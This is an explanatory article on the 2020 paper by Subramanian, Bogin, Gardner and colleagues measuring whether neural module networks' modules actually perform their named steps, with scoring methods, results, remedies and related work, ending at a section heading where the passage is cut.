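# Matt Gardner and colleagues on faithful interpretations from compositional neural networks

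## How neural module networks work and why they seemed to explain themselves

A neural module network answers a question by turning it into a short program and running that program, with a small neural network for each kind of step. Because people can read the program, researchers tended to treat it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, asked whether the small networks carry out their assigned steps. The networks often did not, even when the final answer was right, but changes to design and training brought them closer to doing so, with a modest loss in accuracy.

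Sanjay Subramanian, Ben Bogin, Nitish Gupta, Tomer Wolfson, Sameer Singh, Jonathan Berant and Matt Gardner published the paper in July 2020 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. The first three contributed equally. At the time, Gardner worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which Paul Allen founded. According to a personal page from those years, Gardner was a senior research scientist, mainly interested in getting computers to read and answer questions. Gardner also worked closely with Singh's group at the University of California, Irvine, according to a news item from the university.

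Gardner had also helped to make DROP, a set of test questions about short passages, and a module network for text, which Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. The 2020 paper relies on both. Gupta, Singh and Gardner are authors of the 2019 and 2020 papers, so in the later one they were partly examining their own model.

### From a sentence to a program to an answer

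Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). They observed that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". They assembled a new network for each question from a stock of reusable parts, called modules, instead of sending every question through the same layers.

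Such a model has a parser and an executor. The parser reads the sentence and writes the program, which is a tree of modules. The executor runs the tree against an image or a passage, starting from the leaves, and each module passes its output to the one above. Subramanian and colleagues were interested in the executor. For images, they left out the parser and supplied gold programs, which are annotated programs treated as correct, so that errors in the steps could not be attributed to a wrong program. Their text model needed a parser because most questions had no gold program.

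Take the sentence "All the dogs are black" and this program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In words, the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. Before any module runs, an object detector proposes 36 boxes in each image, and a pretrained model called LXMERT turns every box and every word into a vector. These vectors are contextualized, so the one for "dogs" also carries information from the words around it, including "black".

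1. `find[dogs]` receives the vector for "dogs" and the vectors for all the boxes. It should return a probability for each box, high where the box holds a dog and low elsewhere.
2. `filter[black]` receives those probabilities and the vector for "black". It multiplies each probability by a score of its own, so a box that `find` has ruled out stays out. What remains should be the black dogs.
3. `count` receives a list of box probabilities and returns a number. Strictly, it returns a probability for each whole number from 0 to 72 (two images with 36 boxes each). In the simplest version these probabilities center on the sum of the list.
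4. `equal` receives two such distributions and returns the probability that the two numbers agree. For every number k it multiplies the first distribution's probability of k by the second's, and it adds up the products.

Suppose the picture shows two dogs, one of them black. The left branch might assign a probability of 0.8 to two dogs and 0.2 to one, and the right branch 0.1 to two and 0.9 to one. The probability that the counts agree is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the model answers False.

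`equal` is a fixed formula, so it can only do what its name describes. The same is true of most of the two dozen module types in the image model. Only a handful have learned parameters: `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` (which keeps boxes that have a particular relation to others), `relocate` (which moves from a thing to something connected with it, such as from a dog to its tongue) and some versions of `count`. Whether the program describes what the network does depends on these learned modules.

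### Photographs and football reports

The dogs sentence, which claims that the left image contains twice as many dogs as the right and that at least two dogs in total are standing, comes from NLVR2. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) built this dataset from web photographs and described it in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*. The task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. To collect the data, they showed crowdworkers four pairs of similar pictures and asked for a sentence true of two pairs and false of the other two. Each sentence appears with both labels, so a model cannot guess the answer from the wording alone. The dataset has 107,292 examples and 29,680 different sentences.

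*DROP*, a set of 96,567 questions, does something similar for text. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), with Gardner as last author, took passages from Wikipedia, many of them history articles or summaries of American football games, and had crowdworkers write questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Workers could submit only questions that an existing reading model got wrong. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks how many more dollars it sold for than the estimate. The reading model found the right sentence but did not subtract, and answered "$16.3 million".

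The program for finding the longest touchdown in a passage is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. `find` returns a distribution over the words of the passage, with weight on each mention of a touchdown. The weights add up to one, so the weight is divided among the mentions. In the image model, each box has its own probability, so two dogs can both score near 1. `find-max-num` then links the highlighted mentions to numbers in the passage and moves the weight to the mention with the largest number.

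Gupta and colleagues have the module give each number a new weight, equal to the chance that it would be the largest in a sample of three drawn from the distribution. For a number N, that is the cube of the probability of drawing N or less, minus the cube of the probability of drawing less than N. If the weights on 2, 3 and 4 yards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new weight on 4 is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, and the weight on 2 falls to 0.5³, or about 0.13. Unlike an ordinary maximum, which picks only the largest number, this calculation is differentiable, so an error in the final answer can pass back through it and adjust `find` beneath it.

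### What the training signal leaves open

That backward flow is usually the only training signal a module gets. Under end-task supervision, a training example for the dogs sentence includes the correct verdict, True or False, but not the location of the dogs. Training adjusts all the learned modules together to make the correct verdict more probable.

Andreas and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the names on their modules are "a notational convenience". A module labeled "cat" is initially no more a cat recognizer than a couch recognizer, and it acquires its behavior as a by-product of training on answers. They expected modules to stay in their roles because each one is reused in many different programs.

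But the modules can divide the work in several ways and still give the same answer. In `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, suppose `find` returns only the black dogs and `filter` returns whatever it receives. The count is still correct, so training doesn't penalize the error. Gupta and colleagues described the same problem in text. If the question is how many yards the shortest goal was, the correct answer gives only that goal's length, so training pushes the number-finding module toward returning a single length when it should return all of them. They also reported that training on questions the modules could not express shifted the modules toward handling those questions anyway and made them worse at their intended tasks.

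So some of the 2020 authors already knew about the danger. In 2019 they responded by using only about a quarter of DROP and adding hints about programs or intermediate outputs for at most a tenth of the training questions. They scored the result by its final answers.

### Why the program passed for an explanation

Module networks appealed to researchers as an alternative to black-box models. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, complained that existing models mapped inputs to outputs as black boxes and often learned to exploit biases in the data. Their model generated an explicit program and executed it. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built a module network for questions that need facts from two documents, and concluded that it was "not operating as a black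 box". Gupta and colleagues wrote that their model had "interpretable intermediate outputs by design".

A module network does show more of its computation than an ordinary network. A developer can see the list of steps and the intermediate output of each one, such as the boxes that `find` selected as containing dogs. If the answer is wrong, the developer can go down the tree and look for the step where it went wrong. All of this assumes that each module does what its name says.

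Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that this assumption treats as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that explains itself by highlighting words in its input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and will do better as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

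A module network's program is plausible almost automatically, because its designers chose the modules to match how a person would break the question down. Researchers have to check separately whether the program is faithful.

### How researchers had checked before 2020

Researchers mostly checked whether the modules did their intended jobs by looking at examples. Andreas and colleagues tested their network on synthetic pictures of colored shapes and reported, citing a sample figure, that the color detectors behaved as expected. Jiang and Bansal printed attention maps for four questions. They also reported that the sequence of modules their model chose matched the one an expert would choose for up to 99.9% of questions that go through a linking entity, and for 68.6% of yes-or-no comparisons. These matches are evidence only about the program, since a model can choose `find` and then `relocate`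 every time while `find` does something other than its intended job.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) noted in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that people repeatedly called module networks interpretable without testing the claim with human evaluators. They showed evaluators the intermediate outputs of their own module network and of MAC, a strong model that also works in steps but has no modules. Evaluators rated the clarity of the reasoning from 1 to 4. In a second task, they guessed whether the model's answer would be right or wrong without seeing it. Half the cases were failures, so random guessing would score 50%.

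| Model | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct guesses about success or failure | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, trained with expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Module network, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the module networks clearer, but their guesses beat chance by more than the margin of error only for the network without expert programs, and were worst for the version they rated clearest. Hu and colleagues suspected that this version had learned to imitate the experts' programs while solving the problem some other way. They were suspecting unfaithfulness two years before Gardner and colleagues' paper, though they had no direct test for it. Better guesses would not have shown that the explanations were faithful, since users of the imaginary highlighter predict failures well from highlights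 that explain nothing.

The one real measurement of module outputs, which Subramanian and colleagues do not cite, came from Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) in *Transparency by Design*. They used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids in which the exact position of each object is recorded. For modules that pick out objects by a property such as color, they checked whether the center of the highlighted region fell on the right object, over 1,000 images and 10,000 questions. Their first network answered 98.7% of CLEVR questions correctly, but the precision of its highlighting (roughly, the share that fell in the right place) was only 0.41, largely because of stray attention on the background. A small penalty on stray attention raised precision to 0.90, while answer accuracy fell to 98.5%. With a finer image grid, precision reached 0.98.

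This is good evidence that modules can do what their names suggest, at least in a simple setting with a few shapes and colors and machine-written questions. It also gives a reason not to rely on answer accuracy to judge whether they do, since the precision of the highlighting more than doubled while accuracy barely changed.

Subramanian and colleagues consider Trott, Xiong and Socher's *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (2017) the study most similar to theirs. Trott and colleagues scored whether the objects a model counted in real photographs were the kind the question asked about, with 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for irrelevant objects. They studied only counting questions, which are far less compositional than the sentences of NLVR2 or the questions of DROP.

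## How the authors tested the modules and what they found

If `find` returns only the black dogs and `filter` does nothing, `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` still gives the right number. But the full program for "All the dogs are black" compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs, and with this fault the two would always be equal. The model would answer True for every picture and get many of them wrong, so training would push `find` to return the other dogs too.

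That pressure is limited, because the correct answer depends only on whether the two counts match. Suppose a picture shows three dogs, one of them black. If `find` misses one of the other two, the counts are two and one, and the model still correctly answers False. If all three dogs are black and `find` misses one, the counts are two and two, and the model still correctly answers True.

Subramanian and colleagues open their paper with a picture of two dogs, only one of which is black. A basic module network correctly answered False, but `find[dogs]` failed to pick out one of the dogs. They explain that `find` was also doing part of the filtering meant for `filter`. Lecture slides by Villarreal and Ye (2020), *On Explanations of Question Answering Models*, give the counts for this example as 2.0 and 1.1 when the modules work as intended, and 1.8 and 1.2 in the faulty run. The two counts differ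 in each run, so both runs end in False, and it is hard to tell even from the counts that `find` missed a dog.

The authors call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is close to what a person reading the program would expect. They reason that a program explains a model only if a reader can use it to predict what happens at each step.

### Scoring the image modules

To score the modules, the authors needed to know what each one should return. Experts took 536 examples from the NLVR2 development set and drew boxes around the right objects for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` in each example's program. For the picture of two dogs, that means two boxes for `find` and one for `filter`.

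The authors generated the network's gold programs automatically from Break, a dataset in which crowdworkers had split questions into steps. Some of these programs were more complicated than necessary. The program for "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended" finds the brown dog twice and then relates the dog to its own tongue. The authors note that programs like this use modules in degenerate ways and make learning harder.

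The scoring works as follows.

1. Compare the annotated boxes with the boxes that the object detector proposed. Two boxes align if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size therefore have to share more than two thirds of their area.
2. Count a proposed box as selected if the module gives it a probability above 0.5.
3. Calculate precision, the fraction of selected boxes that align with an annotated box.
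4. Calculate recall, the fraction of annotated boxes that align with at least one selected box.
5. Combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose an annotator has marked three dogs, A, B and C, and `find[dogs]` selects four boxes: two on dog A, one on dog B and one on a cat. Three of the four selected boxes are on dogs, so precision is 3/4. The module found two of the three dogs, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × (3/4 × 2/3) ÷ (3/4 + 2/3), or about 0.71.

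Precision and recall usually have the same numerator, the number of correct hits. Here the numerator is the number of selected boxes (three) for precision and the number of annotated boxes (two) for recall, because several proposed boxes can cover the same dog. Using three for both would give a recall of 3/3 even though the module missed dog C.

The authors calculate these scores for each example and then average over examples, so the F1 they report can be far below both the precision and the recall. If one example has a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1, and another has the reverse, average precision and average recall are both about 0.53, but average F1 is only about 0.1 because F1 is that low in each example.

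### Scoring the text modules

For DROP, the authors annotated 215 questions with gold programs and with the spans of text that each module should highlight. The score adds up the module's weight on each correct span, takes the logarithm of each of these sums, and adds the logarithms together with a minus sign in front:

`score = −(log w₁ + log w₂ + … + log w_N)`

Here `w₁` is the total weight on the first correct span, and N is the number of spans. A lower score is better. If there is one correct span and the module puts all its weight there, the score is 0.

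With two correct spans, a perfect module splits its total weight of one equally, putting 0.5 on each, and scores −2 × log 0.5, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. With three spans, the best possible score is about 3.30. The score therefore depends partly on how many spans a question has, so a 3 on one question may be better than a 2 on another.

The formula also penalizes omissions heavily. If a passage mentions two touchdowns and `find` puts 0.999 of its weight on the first and 0.001 on the second, it scores about 6.9, nearly all of it from the second touchdown. This penalty is useful because a `find` module that has taken over a later step will typically leave out things it should have returned.

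### Good answers from bad steps

The authors tried several designs for the image network's `count` module. The most flexible one receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it can recognize objects itself. With this module, the network answered 71.2% of examples correctly. LXMERT without modules, trained and tested on the same data, answered 71.7% correctly, so the module network provided a readable program with almost no loss of accuracy.

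Its faithfulness F1 was 0.11. The authors calculated that the highest possible score was 0.89, because modules can choose only among the detector's boxes and sometimes none of them fits an annotated object. `find`, the module with the simplest job, scored lowest at 0.12, followed by `filter` at 0.20, `relocate` at 0.27 and `with-relation` at 0.37. In one example, `find` assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

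The average covers both right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers alone can't explain why it is so low. If the network was right on about 71% of the annotated examples, as it was overall, and every wrong answer had a faithfulness of zero, the right answers would still average only about 0.15.

The authors also checked whether 0.11 was an accident of how they combined the scores.

| Method of scoring | Network with flexible `count` | Ceiling |
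|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| All examples pooled | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Average over every use of a module in every image | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, without penalizing boxes that partly overlap a correct one | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The choice of method changes the score a good deal (0.39 versus 0.11), but by every method the network scores less than half of what it could. The pooled figures perhaps show the failure most clearly, since only about 7% of the boxes that the modules selected were on an object that the annotators had marked.

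The text network scored 65.3 F1 on DROP's answers, where F1 measures how well the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one. Its faithfulness score was 11.2, which is hard to interpret by itself because the authors don't give the best achievable score for text and the number of correct spans varies. If the score uses natural logarithms and the module treats all the correct spans equally, 11.2 on a question with two spans would mean that the module put less than half a percent of its weight on each, which is a complete failure. On a question with five, it would mean about 11% on each, where a perfect module would put 20% and score about 8.

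Other versions of the network scored as low as 6.5 on the same 215 questions, which is a safer comparison, so much of the 11.2 was avoidable. The worst modules were `filter` (16.9), `find` (13.7) and the ones that look up numbers and dates (13.0). `relocate` scored 1.5, and the modules that pick the largest or smallest number scored 2.2. Some of that gap probably comes from the formula, since a module that picks the largest number has only one mention to highlight.

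### Whether human labels can measure faithfulness

The module test follows two recommendations from the paper in which Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility. The first is that researchers should not trust a claim that a model is inherently interpretable until someone has tested it. The second is that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since critics can nearly always find some input on which an explanation fails. Subramanian and colleagues present their measure as an example of this graded approach.

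But Jacovi and Goldberg also ruled out human judgments of an explanation's quality and human gold labels as tests of faithfulness. They argued that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Gold labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should do, so researchers who use them measure plausibility instead. For example, a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake, so it will compare badly with labels that describe correct reasoning.

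The annotators' boxes are human gold labels, so the objection applies to them. A `find[dogs]` module that looks for dogs but misclassifies a wolf as one would lose points, even though the program accurately describes this step.

But I think the objection is weaker for modules than for highlighted words, because a module's name is a claim about its output.

A model may rely on different words in a review from the ones people think should matter, and an explanation that shows the words it used is still faithful. But a reader of `find[dogs]` expects the module to return the boxes with dogs in them, and checking this requires labels showing where the dogs are. The labels stand in for what a reader of the program would predict, and if those predictions are usually wrong, the program is a poor guide to the network.

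Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, responded to the module paper by name. They argued that a program does describe the order of computation precisely, since `find` runs first and `filter` receives its output, but that people read the names and attribute to each module a purpose it doesn't have. They proposed the term "aligned faithfulness" for explanations that describe the causal steps accurately and also match the purposes people read into them. The disagreement is mostly about the word "faithful", because they accept the finding and their new criterion depends on human expectations, which the annotators' boxes record.

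Jacovi and Goldberg also showed that a similar collapse can happen in models that first select some words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier provably receives no other input. But the selector could determine the classification and encode it in the pattern of its selections. To test this, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern alone, without the words. It predicted one model's decisions 59.7% of the time on a task where guessing would give 50%, and 41.4% of the time on a task where guessing would give 25%. They noted that this doesn't prove the models use the signal, only that nothing prevents it.

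*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) still cites the rule against human judgment, and some recent tests don't use correct answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten models that handle images and text what they would answer if they received a missing input, and then supplied it. A prediction counts as faithful in this test if it matches what the model then does, even if the model's answer is wrong. On one task the typical model changed its answer in 70.1% of cases, but the typical model did not predict a change in more than 9.6% of cases on any task.

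Another option is to change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this test to language models that fill in a structure, such as a grading rubric, before giving a decision. The researchers correct a faulty rubric and check whether the model's decision changes to match.

In a module network, such a test would replace the output of `find` with the correct boxes and observe the count. This would reveal whether `count` ignores the boxes and does its own recognition, which the annotators' labels cannot show directly. It would not reveal whether `find` returns dogs, so it complements the comparison with the annotators' labels. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness and reported that studies using different methods often reach incompatible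 results.

### Poor recognition or a different job

The problem in the wolf example also occurs in practice. When Subramanian and colleagues looked into low scores, they found that `find` scored 0.71 on average for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. These figures probably come from one of the improved networks, since `find` averaged only 0.12 in the network with the flexible `count`. A module that finds dogs well and safety pins badly is most likely doing the intended job but failing to recognize rare objects.

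Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. Water, grass and the ground are hard to draw boxes around, and they scored low. `relocate` often has to return something small, such as a tongue or the spots on an animal. Its annotated boxes cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`, and even ideal choices among the detector's boxes would score only 0.75.

But poor recognition can't account for most of the 0.11. The network answered almost as well as LXMERT, so it must have picked up much of what was in the pictures. When the authors replaced only the `count` module with a less flexible one, the score of `find` rose, although its design and visual features stayed the same. It rose because the network now depended more on the output of `find` to answer correctly.

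Comparing a module's output with correct labels can also make the module look better than it is. Mascharka and colleagues trained their network on scenes in which cubes were always gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders always came in four other colors. When they swapped the colors, the network's accuracy in identifying shapes fell from 0.90 to 0.22. Its cube detector missed a cyan cube and put some of its attention on a brown cylinder, so it had learned a mixture of shape and color. A comparison with correct labels on scenes with the original colors would have revealed little of this.

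### A network whose modules mostly did their jobs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) also measured module outputs, as Mascharka and colleagues had done. In *CLEVR-Ref+*, they used the same kind of computer-rendered scenes, but their network had to mark the objects that a phrase refers to, such as "the cyan cubes". The network's last module turns internal features into a mask over the image. After training, they attached this module to every earlier step to see which objects that step had picked out. They then compared the masks with the correct ones, which the computer could work out from the scene.

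All the modules did what their names suggest, except one called Unique. Unique should pass on the single object it receives, but its output mask often seemed to cover everything except that object, and the overlap with the correct mask fell by 0.66 on average. The overlap recovered after the next module. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use Unique to prepare the input for the next module.

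*Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review of such systems by Berlot-Attwell (2021), compares this good but imperfect result with the poor one from Subramanian and colleagues. One obvious difference is the scenes, since a few simple solids are much easier to recognize than the contents of web photographs. The training signal also differs. Unlike a True or False answer, a correct mask for "the cyan cubes" gives almost exactly the output that the modules for "cyan" and "cube" should produce together. The result for Unique fits this explanation, because another module always follows it in the phrases that Liu and colleagues generated, so training apparently never compared its own output with a correct mask.

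## Changes to design and training that made modules more faithful

In the network with the flexible `count`, `find` could return nonsense because `count` compensated for it. Subramanian and colleagues looked for ways to make the correct answer depend on each module doing its own job. They limited what some modules could do, trained modules to produce correct intermediate outputs, and kept words meant for one module out of the input to the others.

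### Giving the count module less information

The flexible version, Layer-count, adds up the visual features of all the boxes, weighted by each box's probability, and passes the total through a small neural network that outputs a number.

Sum-count ignores the features and adds up the probabilities. It has no learned parameters, so if the sum is 2 and should be 3, training can fix it only by changing the probabilities that the modules below produce. But Sum-count also adds up small errors. Twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one, even if none of them contains anything relevant. And when the detector proposes two boxes for the same dog, Sum-count counts the dog twice.

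Graph-count handles both problems with fewer than 300 parameters. It comes from Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, who wanted more accurate counts and were not studying faithfulness. It receives the probabilities and the positions of the boxes, but no information about their contents. Suppose three boxes each have a probability of 1, and two of them cover the same dog exactly. The calculation goes like this:

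1. Link every box to every box, including itself, and give each link a weight equal to the product of the two probabilities. Three boxes make nine links of weight 1. Since n separate objects would make n² links, the count is the square root of the total. At this point it is √9 = 3, which is one too many.
2. Remove the links between boxes that overlap, including each box's link to itself. This leaves four links, which join the duplicates to the third box in both directions.
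3. Estimate how many boxes cover the same object and scale their links down accordingly. Each duplicate now counts for half, so the four links add up to 2.
4. Restore each box's link to itself, scaled in the same way. This adds ½ + ½ + 1 = 2.
5. Take the square root of the total. √4 = 2, the correct number of dogs.

In practice, boxes often overlap only partly, and probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1. The learned parameters shape a few rising curves that determine how much weight these intermediate values get, so the module can learn to treat a probability of 5% as almost 0.

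Replacing Layer-count with Sum-count raised the faithfulness F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered answer accuracy from 71.2% to 68.4%. Graph-count had the same F1 as Sum-count but lowered accuracy less, to 69.6%.

F1 was more than twice as high with Graph-count as with Layer-count, although average precision (0.37 and 0.39, respectively) and recall (0.39 for both) were almost the same. F1 rose because the modules more often scored reasonably on both measures in the same example, instead of doing well on one and badly on the other, as they had tended to with Layer-count.

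### Catch-all modules and missing modules

The text network had a more extreme version of the same problem. Its `extract-answer` module bypasses the other steps and picks the answer directly from the passage, which is useful when a question needs reasoning that the other modules can't express. But whenever the parser chooses `extract-answer`, the other modules learn nothing from that question, and the language model that supplies the word vectors learns to do the reasoning internally.

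In 2019, Gupta and colleagues had warned that they expected such a module to make the rest of the network less interpretable. They also thought that, without example programs, it would be hard to steer training away from the shortcut.

The 2020 results support the warning. In a network trained without example programs, removing `extract-answer` improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better for text). Every type of module scored became more faithful, but answer F1 fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

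Having too few modules can also make a network less faithful. Without `find-max-num`, the program for finding the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` has to return only the longest touchdown to get the answer right. To test this, Subramanian and colleagues trained a network without its sorting and comparison modules. In one football report, `find[touchdown run]` missed a two-yard rushing touchdown. The network's faithfulness score was 8.4 and its answer F1 was 63.8.

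Gardner and colleagues call the 8.4 scored by the network without sorting modules a deterioration. It is worse than the 6.5 of a network trained with labels for some intermediate outputs, but better than the 11.2 of the network trained without them. The score is therefore a deterioration only if the network without sorting modules also had the labels, which their description implies but doesn't state.

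### Training modules on their intermediate outputs

A more direct method is to train modules on the outputs they should return. For images, Gardner and colleagues did this before the main training, using GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs that includes programs and object positions. They chose questions such as "Are there any red cars?", which need only `find` and `filter` before the final yes or no.

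Gardner and colleagues labeled a proposed box correct if its overlap with an annotated box was more than 75% of the total area the two covered, and incorrect if the overlap was less than 25%. Training then rewarded the model for reaching the right answer and for having `find` and `filter` give high probabilities to correct boxes and low ones to incorrect boxes. The later training on NLVR2 used only the True or False answers.

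This pre-training raised the faithfulness of the Graph-count network from 0.28 to 0.36, while its accuracy stayed at 69.6%. The `with-relation` module, which depends on the boxes that `find` and `filter` pass to it, also improved, from 0.37 to 0.42, although it had received no labels.

For text, Gardner and colleagues used a rule of thumb from the 2019 network. For a question about the length of the longest touchdown, the rule finds every "touchdown" in the passage and labels the number nearest each one as a correct output for the module that looks up numbers. Similar rules supply labels for dates. The labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are sometimes wrong, since the nearest number could be a score or a player's age.

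Training with labels for numbers and dates improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The score of `find` improved from 13.7 to 7.6, even though the labels were not for its output. The number module depends on `find`, since it can return the length of every touchdown only if `find` returns every touchdown.

Answer scores would barely have shown this improvement. In 2019, Gupta and colleagues found that the same kind of labels raised answer F1 from 76.3 to 77.4 on their smaller set of questions, which they described as a slight effect.

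In *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023) used labels throughout training on GQA. At each step, a module randomly received either the correct input or the previous module's output, with the correct input given less and less often as training went on. Adding a penalty for wrong intermediate outputs raised answer accuracy from 54.8% to 63.0% with one way of matching boxes to labels, and from 53.6% to 63.2% with another.

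These are large gains in accuracy, but Aissa and colleagues checked the intermediate outputs only by looking at examples. In one example, the network first selects a skateboard. The next step should pick out what is white, and since the skateboard isn't white, the network's attention moves to a white building. They present this as a sign that people can follow the network's reasoning. But a reader who thought the step would keep only white skateboards would have expected it to select nothing.

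### Hiding the other words

Even with labels and simpler modules, one module can still do another's work because the word vectors are contextualized. In `filter[red](find[car])`, the vector for "car" can carry information about "red", so `find` can do the filtering itself.

To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word that the program did not assign to the module and had LXMERT compute the vectors from the remaining words. `find[car]` then cannot use the fact that the sentence is about red cars.

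In one example, for a sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` with ordinary vectors selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it matched only llamas that were eating and these weren't. It selected them correctly when the other words were hidden.

In the Graph-count network, this change raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%. Average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules missed fewer of the right objects but selected more wrong ones. Some loss is expected, because context can help with recognition. For example, "bat" alone could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

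### What the changes achieved together

Pre-training and hiding words together raised the Graph-count network's faithfulness score by 0.19, to 0.47, while pre-training alone added 0.08 and hiding words alone added 0.05. Accuracy with both changes was 68.7%, higher than with hidden words alone. The resulting network's faithfulness score was more than four times that of the Layer-count network, but its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower.

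The table compares the image networks under the authors' main scoring method and the three alternatives in their appendix.

| Network | Answer accuracy | Average over examples | All examples pooled | Average over every use of a module | Without penalizing partial overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
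| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Graph-count, pre-trained | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The network with both changes does best under every method of combining the scores. The ranking of the others is less consistent, and when every use of a module counts equally, plain Sum-count (0.48) does slightly better than Graph-count with either change alone.

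Gardner and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the first and last networks could be due to chance. For each example, they swapped the two networks' scores with a probability of one half, then recalculated the overall difference. They repeated this 100,000 times, and fewer than one in a thousand of the shuffled differences were as large as the real one.

Even so, 0.47 is only about half of the achievable 0.89. In the pooled scores, about 34% of the boxes modules selected were on an object the annotators had marked, up from 7%. A developer who inspects a selected box will still usually be looking at a mistake.

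The gains were also uneven. `find` rose from 0.12 to 0.52 and `filter` from 0.20 to 0.41, but `relocate` fell from 0.27 to 0.21. In the pooled scores, `relocate` improved from 0.05 to 0.11, which is still very low. The module had no pre-training of its own, and its targets are small.

### Whether faithful modules cope better with new questions

One might expect faithful modules to work better in unfamiliar programs, because a `find` module that returns all dogs should be useful in any program about dogs, while one that has learned to return only black dogs works in just some of them.

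Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 by training networks on some kinds of program and testing them on others:

- Training programs had at most seven modules, and test programs had more.
- Training programs used `filter` at most once, and test programs used it at least twice.
- No training program contained both `filter` and `with-relation`, and every test program did.

Gardner and colleagues compared Layer-count, Sum-count and the Graph-count network with both changes. The more faithful networks did not generalize better, and Layer-count, the least faithful, tended to do best. This may be because even the best network's modules were often wrong, and their errors are more likely to accumulate in longer programs. Layer-count can partly avoid those errors by using the visual features directly.

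The result for text was very different. Gardner and colleagues trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than", with gold programs for both. It scored 32.3 F1 on the new questions without labels for intermediate outputs and 78.3 with them.

Labels could matter so much here because `find-min-num` depends on the output of `find`. A network trained only on questions about the longest touchdown can answer them even if `find` returns only that one. When a question is about the shortest, `find-min-num` then receives a list of one touchdown and returns the longest. If `find` returns all the touchdowns, the formula for the minimum works without further training. This split tests exactly the fault that the labels correct, so it favors them, and the gain may not carry over to other kinds of new question.

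Generalization also depends on parts of the network that these remedies don't change. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) varied how finely they divided a network into parts. Generalization improved most when they divided the image encoder, which turns the picture into features and is usually shared across all tasks in module networks.

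D'Amario and colleagues tested networks on computer-rendered scenes where cubes and cylinders swapped colors between training and testing. When they gave separate encoders to groups of tasks such as counting, color and shape, accuracy on the new combinations of shape and color rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. They did not measure whether the modules did their intended jobs, so their results don't show whether the network that generalized better was also more faithful.

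### Training related questions to agree

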